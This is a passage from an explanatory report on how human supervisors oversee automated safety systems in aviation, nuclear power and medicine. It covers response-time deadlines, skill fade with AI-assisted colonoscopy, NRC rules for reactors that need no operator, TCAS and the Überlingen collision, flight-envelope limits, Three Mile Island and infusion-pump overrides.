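|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 50% of responses | None |
| 8 seconds | 30% | None |
| 10 seconds | None | 60% |
| 11 seconds | None | 40% |
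| 15 seconds | 15% | None |
| 60 seconds | 5% | None |
| Average | 9.65 seconds | 10.4 seconds |
| Too late | 20% | None |

The average response time is under 12 seconds for both displays and shorter for display A, but display A's users still respond too late one time in five. Training that cut their fastest responses from 4 seconds to 2 would lower the average by a second without preventing any accidents. The designer needs to know how many responses miss the deadline, which depends on the slow ones.

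The deadline can vary too. If *H* is only 6 seconds in one emergency out of ten, display A fails in half of those and in 20% of the rest, or 23% overall. Display B fails in all the fast emergencies and none of the others, or 10% overall. Display B is still better, but a designer who tested only typical emergencies would have missed its weakness.

An average response time also leaves out supervisors who never respond, such as those who have fallen asleep. A test in which everyone knows that an alarm is coming will include few such people.

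Measuring how often supervisors respond too late takes many trials. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one response in 1,000 is late, a manufacturer would need about 3,000 realistic trials with no late responses. Few organisations could run that many with working pilots or reactor operators, so claims that supervisors will almost always respond in time usually rest partly on judgement.

### Seconds, minutes and half an hour

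Supervisors in aviation, nuclear power and medicine have very different amounts of time to intervene. The traditional allowance for an autopilot failure in cruise is three seconds, the same reaction time that Boeing used for MCAS. That figure came from instructions to test pilots rather than studies of airline crews.

Nuclear analysts usually assume that people respond much more slowly. Analysts credit a human action when they count on it to prevent or limit an accident. By a convention common in several European countries, they credit no control-room action in the first 30 minutes, so automatic systems have to keep the plant safe until then. US practice is more flexible, and the NRC can accept earlier actions if the applicant shows that operators have more time than they need.

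The half-hour is a cautious allowance, not an estimate of operators' usual response time. Salem's operators tripped the reactor by hand in 3 and 25 seconds, but a designer who relied on those times would be treating two good responses as the slowest. The convention works for reactors because automatic systems can shut a reactor down and cool it for half an hour. An autopilot can fly an aircraft for hours, but the emergency may be a failure of the autopilot itself.

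An anaesthetist supervising closed-loop sedation, in which a device adjusts the drug according to the patient's measured response, has an intermediate amount of time to intervene. If the device gives too much and a healthy adult who was breathing ordinary air stops breathing, blood oxygen falls dangerously low in roughly a minute. Breathing pure oxygen beforehand can extend this to several minutes, though the time is shorter for children and people with obesity. The anaesthetist has to support the patient's breathing as well as stop the pump, because the drug already in the body keeps working, and *H* must leave time for that support.

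The anaesthetist can therefore lengthen *H* by giving oxygen before anything goes wrong. This is often more dependable than trying to shorten *R*, because it helps slow responders as much as fast ones.

### One pilot at the controls in cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), in which one pilot stays alone in the cockpit during the cruise while the other sleeps. This would let airlines fly long routes with fewer pilots. EASA commissioned Dutch and German research centres to assess whether eMCO could be as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, conclude that this cannot currently be demonstrated. The main difficulties they identify are detecting that the lone pilot is incapacitated, replacing the second pilot's checks, and getting the sleeping pilot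 awake and fit to help.

Pilots already take short naps in flight. Under EASA's guidance on "controlled rest", a nap lasts at most 45 minutes, and the pilot then waits 20 minutes before taking control. In the concept the researchers tested, the other pilot would be away for 150 minutes, including time to wake up, recover and hear a briefing.

People find it hard to stay attentive during long, quiet watches. In experiments in the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer moving round a dial in equal steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour. Trained pilots showed similar strains in the simulator trials for EASA. In 80% of crews, pilots reported high fatigue during the single-pilot period. Those at the controls felt bored throughout, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

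With two pilots in the cockpit, one can notice that the other has stopped responding, but this can take minutes. Rutten and colleagues cite a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, in which the pilot does not simply collapse, where the other pilot took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice, and 90 seconds on average. They recommend that an automatic detector perform about as well as a colleague, with that average as the benchmark. A detector could match the average and still take ten minutes in the worst cases, so the requirement should also cover the slowest detections.

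Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes. If incapacitation is equally likely at any moment between checks, they would discover it after 7.5 minutes on average and 15 at most. They might not notice that a pilot who answers routine questions is no longer thinking clearly. Many cargo flights carry no cabin crew.

A device could instead ask the pilot to press a button at intervals, like the vigilance devices that train drivers use. Prompts every 3 minutes would reach an incapacitated pilot after 1.5 minutes on average, but a pilot would have to answer 50 of them in a 150-minute period. A healthy pilot who accidentally missed 1% of them would set off at least one false alarm in about 39% of such periods, and each alarm might wake the other pilot. Less frequent prompts would cause fewer false alarms but delay detection. Cameras that measure how far the eyelids are closed avoid the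 interruptions, but the researchers doubt that cameras work reliably in all lighting and with sunglasses. The researchers found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation.

After a problem is detected, a pilot woken to help may need time to recover from sleep inertia, a period of grogginess and poor judgement that earlier studies suggest can last up to 35 minutes. In one set of simulator trials, most pilots had difficulty following a rule that kept the waking pilot away from the controls until it had passed. Several called a fixed recovery time unrealistic, especially if the sleeper was the captain. People also judge their own sleep inertia poorly, so it isn't safe to let them decide when they are ready instead.

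Some emergencies leave no time for recovery. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. To be sure of staying conscious, the sleeping pilot would have to wake, understand what had happened and put on an oxygen mask within 15 seconds. The researchers could not say whether this is feasible. An automatic emergency descent would help the aircraft, but the pilot would still need the mask.

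In one trial, crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted single-pilot period as without one. This is weak evidence that sleep inertia is harmless, because few crews took part and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started. Crews also reported finding it hard to resume working as a team.

A second pilot can help correct the first pilot's mistakes as well as take over. During a simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to and corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. Software can check predictable tasks, such as calculations, but the researchers found no replacement for a colleague who can question a decision. Some pilots would also need to leave the controls during a 150-minute period, because healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet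 breaks on average.

In the trials, pilots who woke their colleague early in a developing medical emergency had a lower workload than those who waited, which suggests a useful procedure. Requiring pilots to call for help when trouble first appears would start the recovery period sooner, although it would also interrupt more sleep unnecessarily.

AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA wants more research and new technology before it will recommend single-pilot operations on large airliners. The agency had already postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*). IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, doubts that anyone could ever manage the new risks well enough. EASA's study stops short of that conclusion, since manufacturers had not given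 the researchers details of the systems they were developing, and nobody could test whether those systems would make up for the missing pilot. IFALPA also represents people whose jobs are at stake, but its concerns about fatigue, workload and incapacitation match those in the study.

To make the concept safe, manufacturers would probably have to design the aircraft to fly without human help for as long as the sleeping pilot might need before taking over. If the pilot needs 35 minutes, that is close to the nuclear convention, but the aircraft has to keep flying throughout. Rutten and colleagues therefore treat an autopilot that still works after a system failure as a precondition.

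### Skills that fade

A supervisor who notices a problem in time still has to know what to do, and automation can erode that ability by taking away practice. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Ynet's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* describes a study at four Polish centres that began using AI to highlight growths in late 2021. The researchers compared examinations done without AI before its introduction with those done without it afterwards. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

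Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the centres introduced AI, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. According to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills*, the 95% confidence interval for this 6-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the effect could be small or very large.

Differences in the patients' age and sex do not explain the fall. After AI was introduced, the unadjusted odds of finding an adenoma were about 0.73 times the earlier odds, and the researchers' adjusted figure was 0.69. The centres then assigned examinations to AI or no AI at random, which makes it less likely that doctors kept the AI for difficult cases.

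The study still cannot establish that AI caused the fall. It compares two periods at the same centres, without a group of centres that never used AI, so other changes between the periods could have contributed. It also cannot distinguish a loss of skill from a loss of effort. Doctors who had become used to AI may have looked less carefully when it was off, and a reminder might correct that faster than retraining would. The researchers wrote only that exposure "might" reduce detection. The study covered about seven months, so it does not show whether the effect would grow or fade.

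Even a real loss of skill could be worth accepting for patients as a whole. Suppose AI raises detection by 3 percentage points when doctors use it, and lowers it by 6 when they don't. If *u* is the share of examinations without AI, patients benefit overall as long as

3(1 − *u*) > 6*u*

which means *u* must be below one-third. Occasional outages would not cancel the benefit. But this counts only how many adenomas doctors find. If the doctor is also supposed to notice when the AI has gone wrong, the lost skill weakens that check on every examination, including those in which the AI is working normally.

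The natural remedy for supervisors' loss of skill is regular practice without the machine, on real cases or in a simulator. This takes time, and in medicine it may mean withholding a useful tool from some patients. The practice also has to include the rare failures that supervisors are there to catch, since routine work does not teach them to recognise an unfamiliar fault.

### Reactors that need no operator action

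Designers can avoid depending on a supervisor's attention and skill by building a plant that stays safe if nobody intervenes. The NRC's Part 53 rule, an optional way to license new reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026, as Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* explains. The rule creates a licensing class for "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", plants whose safety analysis does not rely on human action. Every other plant under Part 53 is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility".

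The eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (the eCFR is the US government's online edition of its regulations) sets five criteria:

1. The plant meets the NRC's safety limits without relying on anyone to control an accident.
2. A risk analysis shows that this holds for all the events that designers must study.
3. No function needed for safety depends on a credited human action.
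4. The safety features keep working despite any credible human error, and nobody has to operate them by hand if equipment fails.
5. Adequate defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection in case one fails, requires no important human action.

The fourth criterion covers harmful actions as well as failures to act. A plant would not qualify if its operators could credibly cut back cooling that it needed, as they did at Three Mile Island, even if it otherwise needed no help from them.

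For these plants, whether an analysed accident does harm no longer depends on how much time the operator has to act. The analysis should give the same result even if the operator does nothing. The MCAS redesign followed similar reasoning and stopped relying on the crew to respond quickly.

### What the operators still have to do

These plants still have operators. The rule creates a new class, "generally licensed reactor operators", who are licensed automatically under the rule once they have met the training and examination requirements and taken a job that requires a licence. Operators at other plants apply to the NRC individually.

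The eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* requires enough of these operators to "continually monitor" fuelled reactors and to ensure that someone is always responsible for the plant. They must be able to do the following:

- receive operating data, including reactor measurements and the information needed to assess an emergency
- promptly send operations and maintenance staff where they are needed
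- carry out their duties under the emergency plan immediately
- start an immediate shutdown of the reactor from wherever they are working

The rule does not require operators to be in a control room. In its response to public comments, the NRC (2026) expects some designs to combine the operator's job with other work on the site. It points out that a good alarm display is then inadequate if the operator is elsewhere in the plant and can't hear it. A company therefore has to show how information will reach the operator as well as how the display will present it.

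Operators also need the knowledge to use these powers. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility licensee requirements related to generally licensed reactor operators* requires them to be qualified to understand plant data, evaluate emergencies, judge whether equipment is fit for use, keep radioactive releases within limits and notify the authorities. Unlike operators at interaction-dependent plants, they may use a simulator to maintain their proficiency.

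Only licensed operators may work a nuclear reactor's controls, which the eCFR defines as equipment that directly affects the reactor's power or its chain reaction. Automation has more freedom during load following, when a plant adjusts its output to match demand. Under the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, an automatic protection system, an automated controller or an operator must be able to immediately refuse a demand that could endanger the plant, so a person need not supervise each change.

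People still make the decisions in emergencies that the rules do not cover. A plant may depart from its licence conditions if public safety immediately requires it and no permitted action would obviously protect the public as well. An operator must approve the departure first, even at a plant whose safety analysis needs no operator. The approval must come from a generally licensed operator or, at other plants, a senior operator.

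### Objections to the new class of operator

One commenter opposed the new class of operators and wanted them to meet the same medical standards as other reactor operators. The NRC replied that other operators face stricter medical standards because they have safety functions to perform, while these operators have none. The new operators remain subject to fitness-for-duty rules. The NRC's reply is consistent with the five criteria, but it depends on the analysis behind them being right. If an unforeseen accident did require an operator to act, nobody would have checked that operator's health to the usual standard.

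Romney Duffey asked how the NRC would judge whether a plant had enough backup, given that risk analyses never include every scenario. The NRC answered that designs differ too much for one standard and that it would judge each application separately. The NRC did not explain how anyone would allow for the missing scenarios. The requirement to keep a trained operator with a shutdown switch partly addresses this problem, because the operator can respond to something the analysts did not imagine.

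Other commenters thought the rule too strict. One asked the NRC to count a plant as self-reliant if it needed no operator for a fixed period, and suggested 72 hours or seven days. The NRC refused because it wants each plant to reach a defined end state without credited human action, however long that takes. A fixed period would be simpler to check, but a plant could pass and still need an operator after the period ended. But a plant that needs help only after a week hardly depends on an operator's quick reactions, and the rule puts it in the same class as one that needs help within an hour.

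Tom Gurdziel proposed listing digital software and controls as a means of protecting a plant from human error. The NRC declined because it wants highly robust mechanisms, such as the physical properties of the design or specially engineered protections. Elsewhere in its response, it lets applicants choose between automation, inherent characteristics and other methods. But an applicant who relies on software will have to show that the protection is robust. That requirement is sensible because software can fail in every channel at once.

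Michael Keller of Hybrid Power Technologies wanted one person on each shift to have authority over all operations, and attributed early nuclear accidents partly to the difficulty of managing a complex plant. The NRC called this too restrictive and said it would review the division of roles at each plant. That flexibility may suit a small reactor with two staff. At a larger plant, if authority is unclear, staff could use up the time they have to intervene while they work out who should act, so the review needs to settle that in advance.

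At least one comment made the rule stricter. A commenter pointed out that the draft guaranteed an immediate shutdown switch to operators at self-reliant plants but not to operators at interaction-dependent plants, who might also work off-site. The NRC agreed and extended the requirement to both. Otherwise, the plants that depended more on their operators would have had a weaker guarantee that those operators could stop the reactor.

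### One operator for many reactors

The NRC has since proposed going further for very small reactors. Its *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), published in May, would create a separate Part 57. An executive order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final version. The NRC says the proposal would permit off-site or autonomous operation. According to Power Magazine, it could also let one licensed operator oversee a fleet of reactors.

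Sharing an operator adds waiting time to *R*. Suppose one person supervises ten reactors and needs 6 minutes to assess a problem at each. If problems arise separately, the operator can usually start at once. But if a storm or a faulty software update affects all ten, the last reactor waits 54 minutes before anyone looks at it. The delay depends on how often problems coincide, so designers can't estimate it from the average number of problems per day. A reactor that truly needs no human action can wait that long, but if the safety analysis has missed a fault common to the whole fleet, all ten reactors may need the operator at the same moment.

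## Override rules when person and machine disagree

An override rule settles in advance whose command takes effect when a supervisor and a machine disagree. Without one, people have to choose within seconds which instruction to obey, and two people may choose differently. In 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany after their crews made different choices.

### How a collision advisory works

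The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a computer on board an aircraft that warns of collisions independently of air traffic control. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, describes how it works:

1. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft, which are radios that reply with the aircraft's altitude.
2. It works out each aircraft's distance from the delay in the reply and its direction from the antenna, then projects its path.
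3. Every second, it recalculates the time left until the closest approach. Above 20,000 feet, it gives a traffic advisory, a general warning, when 48 seconds remain.
4. When 35 seconds remain, it gives a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate, so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend".
5. It can strengthen or reverse the advisory if the aircraft are not separating, and it announces "clear of conflict" when the danger is over.

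The designers assume that a pilot reacts to an advisory to climb or descend within 5 seconds, then accelerates at a quarter of the force of gravity for 3.1 seconds to reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. The aircraft therefore moves about 700 feet up or down within 35 seconds of the advisory. Two aircraft that start at the same height end up about 1,400 feet apart if both crews obey, and 700 feet apart if one obeys and the other stays level. If one crew obeys and the other does the opposite of its advisory, both aircraft move in the same direction and stay at the same height. Flying against an advisory is therefore much more dangerous than ignoring it.

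### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near the town of Überlingen. A single controller was working in Zurich while a colleague rested, and he did not notice the conflict in time. An alarm alerted controllers in Karlsruhe about two minutes before the aircraft collided. They tried eleven times to phone Zurich but could not get through.

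| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | Controller begins telling the crew to descend | |
| 36 | Advisory to climb, as the crew starts down | Advisory to descend, which the crew follows |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
| 22 | | Advisory to descend faster |
| 13 | | Crew tells Zurich about its TCAS descent |
| 8 | Advisory to climb faster | |

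The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the advisory to climb, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second instruction cut off the discussion. Eight seconds before impact, the aircraft were less than 100 feet apart in height and descending at almost the same rate. The collision killed all 71 people on board the two aircraft.

The controller did not know about either advisory. TCAS had no active link to send them to the ground, and a busy radio channel delayed the Boeing crew's report until 23 seconds after their advisory.

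The written rules also left unclear whether pilots should follow a TCAS advisory or the controller. International procedures warned against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory, but preserved the captain's "best judgement and full authority". The manufacturer's guide told pilots to follow an advisory even against a controller's clearance, yet called TCAS a backup to air traffic control. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory, but described air traffic control and looking out of the window as the most important protections. The Tupolev's crew had never practised responding to advisories in a simulator.

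The collision would not have happened if both crews had obeyed TCAS, and probably not if both had ignored it, because the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. With a rule of this kind, it matters most that everyone follows the same one.

When TCAS and a controller disagree, TCAS is the better choice to follow because it coordinates both aircraft at once, whereas a controller speaks to one crew at a time and may be busy or mistaken. In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) gave TCAS resolution advisories precedence over controllers' instructions, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. Switzerland's aviation regulator, FOCA, explains in *Resolution advisories* (2025) that pilots must follow them immediately, even if they contradict air traffic control.

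That precedence has exceptions. US guidance from 2001, which BFU quotes, let pilots disregard an advisory if following it would endanger the flight, or if they could definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. Near the ground, TCAS stops giving resolution advisories because a descent could be more dangerous than the other aircraft. NASA's *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop* explains that a US working group is reconsidering the cut-off heights after an airliner and an army helicopter collided in Washington in January 2025. In *Preliminary Results Summary*, Rorie and Sadler (2026) asked 12 pilots about lowering the cut-off for the newer system, ACAS Xa, from 900 to 500 feet on approach and from 1,100 to 400 feet on departure.

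### How often pilots follow advisories

Giving the machine precedence does not ensure that people obey it. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds, using a year of radar data from busy European airspace. After 8 seconds, only 37.9% of crews were flying at the vertical speed the advisory required.

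That test is too strict for a crew in level flight that receives an instruction to climb or descend, because the standard response takes 8.1 seconds. A second method, which allowed for reaction time and acceleration, raised the figure to 55.0%. Another 31.4% of crews were manoeuvring in the right direction but too weakly, so about 86% were doing at least part of what the advisory required.

Compliance was lowest for advisories to climb or descend. By either method, it never exceeded 33%, even 16 seconds after the advisory, so slow reactions cannot fully explain the low rate. By the second method, about 5% of crews flew in the opposite direction to the one advised. FlightGlobal reported a much higher figure from the study's first edition, 33% across all advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski now suspect that the stricter method counts too many responses as opposite.

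They did not investigate why crews failed to comply, but training may be part of the reason. *TCAS RA Survey* reports that pilots train for some of the rarer advisories only about 30% of the time, and that about 5% of pilots involved in non-compliance had received no TCAS training in five years. Most of the others had received training in that period, so more training alone may not solve the problem.

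Airbus instead lets the autopilot fly the collision-avoidance manoeuvre on some aircraft. According to 50 SKY SHADES, it equipped the A380 and A350 this way partly because it feared that pilots would respond too slowly or incorrectly. The pilot can stop the manoeuvre but does not have to start it, so the aircraft still avoids the collision if the pilot freezes. However, the aircraft will also follow a false advisory unless the pilot intervenes.

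### Hard and soft flight limits

Flight-envelope protection limits what pilots can do with an aircraft, to keep it from stalling, rolling too far or breaking up. Pilots cannot exceed a hard limit, but they can exceed a soft one with deliberate effort or by confirming that they mean to. Airbus mainly uses hard limits on its computer-controlled airliners, and Boeing mainly uses soft ones. The table compares two models in normal operation.

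| Danger | Airbus A320 | Boeing 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling too far | The aircraft will not bank beyond 67 degrees | Beyond 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can hold it there |
| Stalling | Even with the stick fully back, the computers hold the wing below its stalling angle | The column becomes heavier to pull, but the pilot can still stall the aircraft |
| Overloading the structure | With the flaps up, the computers allow at most 2.5 g | No fixed cap on g |

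The main advantage of a hard limit is speed. If a terrain warning sounds, an A320 pilot can pull the stick fully back without judging how close the wing is to stalling. A 777 pilot also gets help, but has to judge when to stop pulling.

Soft limits let pilots exceed the normal limits in emergencies when doing so is the lesser danger. In 1985, a China Airlines 747 fell more than 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and its crew pulled about 5 g while recovering. The aircraft landed with serious damage but no deaths. An A320's limit would have blocked a pull that hard. However, the fall began when the crew let the aircraft roll too far after an engine lost power, and a limit on bank might have prevented the emergency.

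Both arguments depend on the computers having accurate data about what the aircraft is doing. Airbus aircraft drop most of their hard limits when the computers detect certain failures, which gives the pilots more freedom when the data are in doubt. False data are more dangerous when the computers do not detect the error.

### False data on Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched down at 37,000 feet, injuring at least 110 of its 303 passengers. *In-flight upset* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2011) reports that one of the aircraft's three air data units had begun sending brief false values, or spikes, two minutes earlier. The flight control computers responded to spikes in the angle of attack data by pushing the nose down.

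The ATSB had found earlier in the investigation that the other two units were working correctly. The computers were supposed to filter out a reading that disagreed with the others. When a spike appeared, they used the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then went back to live data. If another spike arrived at that moment, it could get through. *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*, published by flyingpenguin, quotes the investigators' explanation that the algorithm could not handle spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Having three units therefore gave less protection than one would expect, because the software did not always use the two good readings to reject the bad one.

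The captain pulled back on the stick at once, but this seemed to have no effect at first. Pilots' commands go through the same computers that enforce the limits, so those computers can reduce or block a correct command as easily as a dangerous one. A soft limit would have let the captain oppose the movement sooner, though unbelted passengers would probably still have hit the ceiling.

Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive* reports that the QF72 dive was the only known case of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. Airbus redesigned the algorithm, although investigators never discovered what had triggered the false data. The redesign was sensible even without a known trigger, because a filter that rejects spikes in the data works whatever causes them.

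Voting among sensors can also fail by rejecting the good one. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze in similar positions while the aircraft was climbing. The computers used the two that agreed and rejected the third, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent. The pilots had to keep pulling back until they switched off one of the air data units, which removed the hard limit. A hard limit needs an off switch, and crews need to learn in advance which switch it is.

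### The A320 upset of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air. It lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, which appears in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). The pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to preliminary information in BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*.

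The suspected cause was the elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. According to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*, Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. EASA says a software update introduced the weakness. On Qantas flight 72, by contrast, the false data came from outside the flight control computers.

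The cause of the JetBlue upset remains uncertain. BEA's information suggests that it happened as one ELAC took over from another, and AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that experts disagree about whether radiation or the switchover caused it. Regulators acted despite this uncertainty. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) warns that, in the worst case, an uncommanded elevator movement could exceed what the aircraft's structure can withstand. The emergency directive it replaced had required airlines to fix each affected aircraft before its next flight after 29 November 2025, but allowed up to three flights without passengers to reach a repair site.

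The fix was to replace software version L104 with L103+. Airbus soon had fewer than 100 of about 6,000 aircraft left to modify, according to FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue*. Grounding so many aircraft on the evidence of one upset was practical because a usable alternative was ready. If Airbus had needed to write and test new software first, regulators would have had to choose between a long grounding and letting the aircraft fly with a known risk.

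### Three Mile Island

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, people made the opposite error by overriding an automatic system that was working correctly. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open after the reactor had shut down, and cooling water escaped through it. Emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes later to replace the water, but the operators overrode them.

The operators did not know about the leak. A light on their panel had gone out when the valve received its signal to close, but the valve had stayed open. They also saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the pressure in the cooling system. They had been trained not to let the tank fill completely, and they took the rising level to mean that the reactor had plenty of water. Within minutes, they shut down one of the two emergency pumps that were running and sharply reduced the flow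 from the other.

More than two hours passed before anyone closed a backup valve to stop the leak, and about half the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling running.

The operators at Three Mile Island were responding reasonably to misleading instruments, although the accident is often used to argue for keeping people away from safety systems. Automatic cooling cannot be left running in every situation, because pumping in too much cold water can damage equipment. Someone or something has to decide when to stop it, and a rule that a protective action must run to completion does not specify when that is.

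Soon after the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC told plants of this type to keep the high-pressure pumps running until specific conditions were met. Under one option, operators could turn the pumps off after 20 minutes if the reactor coolant was at least 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point. The coolant at Three Mile Island was boiling, so the operators would have had to leave the pumps on. Operators could still override the automatic system, but they had to rely on a measurement rather than a general impression that there was enough water. The NRC also required a direct indication of whether relief valves were open.

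### Departing from a reactor's licence

Operators may also have to override a written rule. A reactor's licence and technical specifications set limits on its operation and list the equipment that must be working. The people who write them cannot foresee every emergency, so following them exactly could sometimes make an accident worse.

The emergency exception in the Part 53 rule follows an older US regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(x). That regulation lets a plant depart from its license requirements when public safety immediately requires it and no permitted action that would give adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent. Paragraph (y) requires prior approval from at least a licensed senior operator or, at a plant that has permanently shut down, a certified fuel handler.

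Suppose a specification forbids operators to connect two water systems, but connecting them appears to be the only way to keep the fuel covered. The senior operator can approve the connection without first asking the NRC. The plant must then notify the NRC as soon as practical, within an hour at most, and submit a written report later. Reporting afterward gives the operator time to act, and knowing that the decision will be reviewed discourages unnecessary departures from the specification.

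The rule only gives permission, so a senior operator's approval will not open a valve that an interlock holds shut. The rule also offers little protection against a mistaken diagnosis. The operators at Three Mile Island thought they were following their training, so they would have seen no reason to ask for permission to depart from it.

### Dose limits on infusion pumps

Hospital infusion pumps deliver drugs into a vein at a rate that a nurse enters. A "smart" pump also contains a drug library, a list of dose limits that the hospital sets for each drug and often for each ward. If a dose exceeds a soft limit, the pump displays a warning and the nurse can confirm the dose or change it. If it exceeds a hard limit, the pump will not start until the nurse enters a lower dose.

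Suppose a doctor orders 5 mg an hour of a drug with a soft limit of 10 and a hard limit of 20. A nurse who accidentally enters 50 has to correct it. One who enters 15 gets a warning but can confirm the entry anyway, and one who enters 8 gets no warning at all. The limits work best against large errors, such as a missing decimal point.

The hard limit, like the cap on an insulin pump, has to be above any dose a patient might legitimately need. The soft limit can be lower, but if it is too low, nurses will see so many warnings about correct doses that they override the warnings by habit.

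Nurses can often avoid both limits by running the pump without its drug library. *A controlled trial of smart infusion pumps to improve medication safety in critically ill patients* (Rothschild, Keohane and colleagues, 2005) compared periods with the warnings on and off in 744 admissions for heart surgery. Nurses bypassed the library in about a quarter of infusions when the warnings were on. The rate of serious medication errors was 2.41 per 100 patient-pump-days with the warnings and 2.03 without them, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial found no benefit from the warnings as nurses used them.

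Hard limits have prevented some dangerous mistakes. In *Impact of implementing smart infusion pumps in a pediatric intensive care unit* (2013), Manrique-Rodríguez and colleagues reported that pumps in a Spanish hospital had intercepted 92 programming errors, about 97% of them above a hard limit. They judged that nearly half could have had moderate, serious or catastrophic consequences. This is good evidence that the limits catch errors, but the study had no comparison group, so it could not measure how much harm they prevented.

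Nurses can have a high override rate without being careless. Suppose a pump gives 1,000 soft warnings, and 50 of them concern real mistakes. If nurses confirm all 950 correct doses and 10 of the mistakes, they override 96% of the warnings and still catch 40 mistakes. If they confirm everything, they override 100% and catch none.

Hospitals need to know which overrides were wrong. Adrian Wong, Mary Amato and colleagues studied overrides of prescribing software warnings in *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit* (2018), and judged 81.6% of 2,448 overrides appropriate. Actual or potential drug harm followed 2.74 of every 100 appropriate overrides and 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate ones. Fewer than one in five overrides were inappropriate, but they accounted for more than half of these events. The rates may not apply to nurses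 overriding infusion pump warnings, since doctors override prescribing warnings in different circumstances, but a hospital could review its pump overrides in the same way.

### Designing an override

Designers first have to decide who may override the machine. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) includes "defer to people" among its fourteen design principles. That is a reasonable starting point when the person has information the machine lacks, as when a nurse knows that a patient has built up a tolerance to a painkiller and needs an unusually high dose. The Zurich controller had less information than TCAS about the last 36 seconds before the collision, and so had no good basis for overruling it. Designers can also allow overrides in one direction only, as on a pump that lets a nurse stop an infusion at any time but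 not exceed a hard limit.

An override should take enough effort to prevent accidental use, but not so much that it delays necessary use. Auto GCAS, which pulls fighter jets away from the ground, is an example. NLR recounts that in tests of an early version, the aircraft could lose hundreds of feet of altitude if the pilot overrode the system for 0.3 seconds. The designers therefore locked out the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery but let the pilot pull up harder. The pilot can still switch the system off at once, with a paddle on the control stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force (about 85 newtons), and a nervous twitch will not trigger either method.

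On an infusion pump, a second button press takes almost no effort and soon becomes a habit. Asking the nurse to re-enter the dose would catch more typing errors, but not a wrong dose that the nurse believes is right. A second nurse's approval might catch that, but it could take minutes that a patient with collapsing blood pressure does not have. Hospitals can reserve such checks for drugs that are dangerous and rarely urgent.

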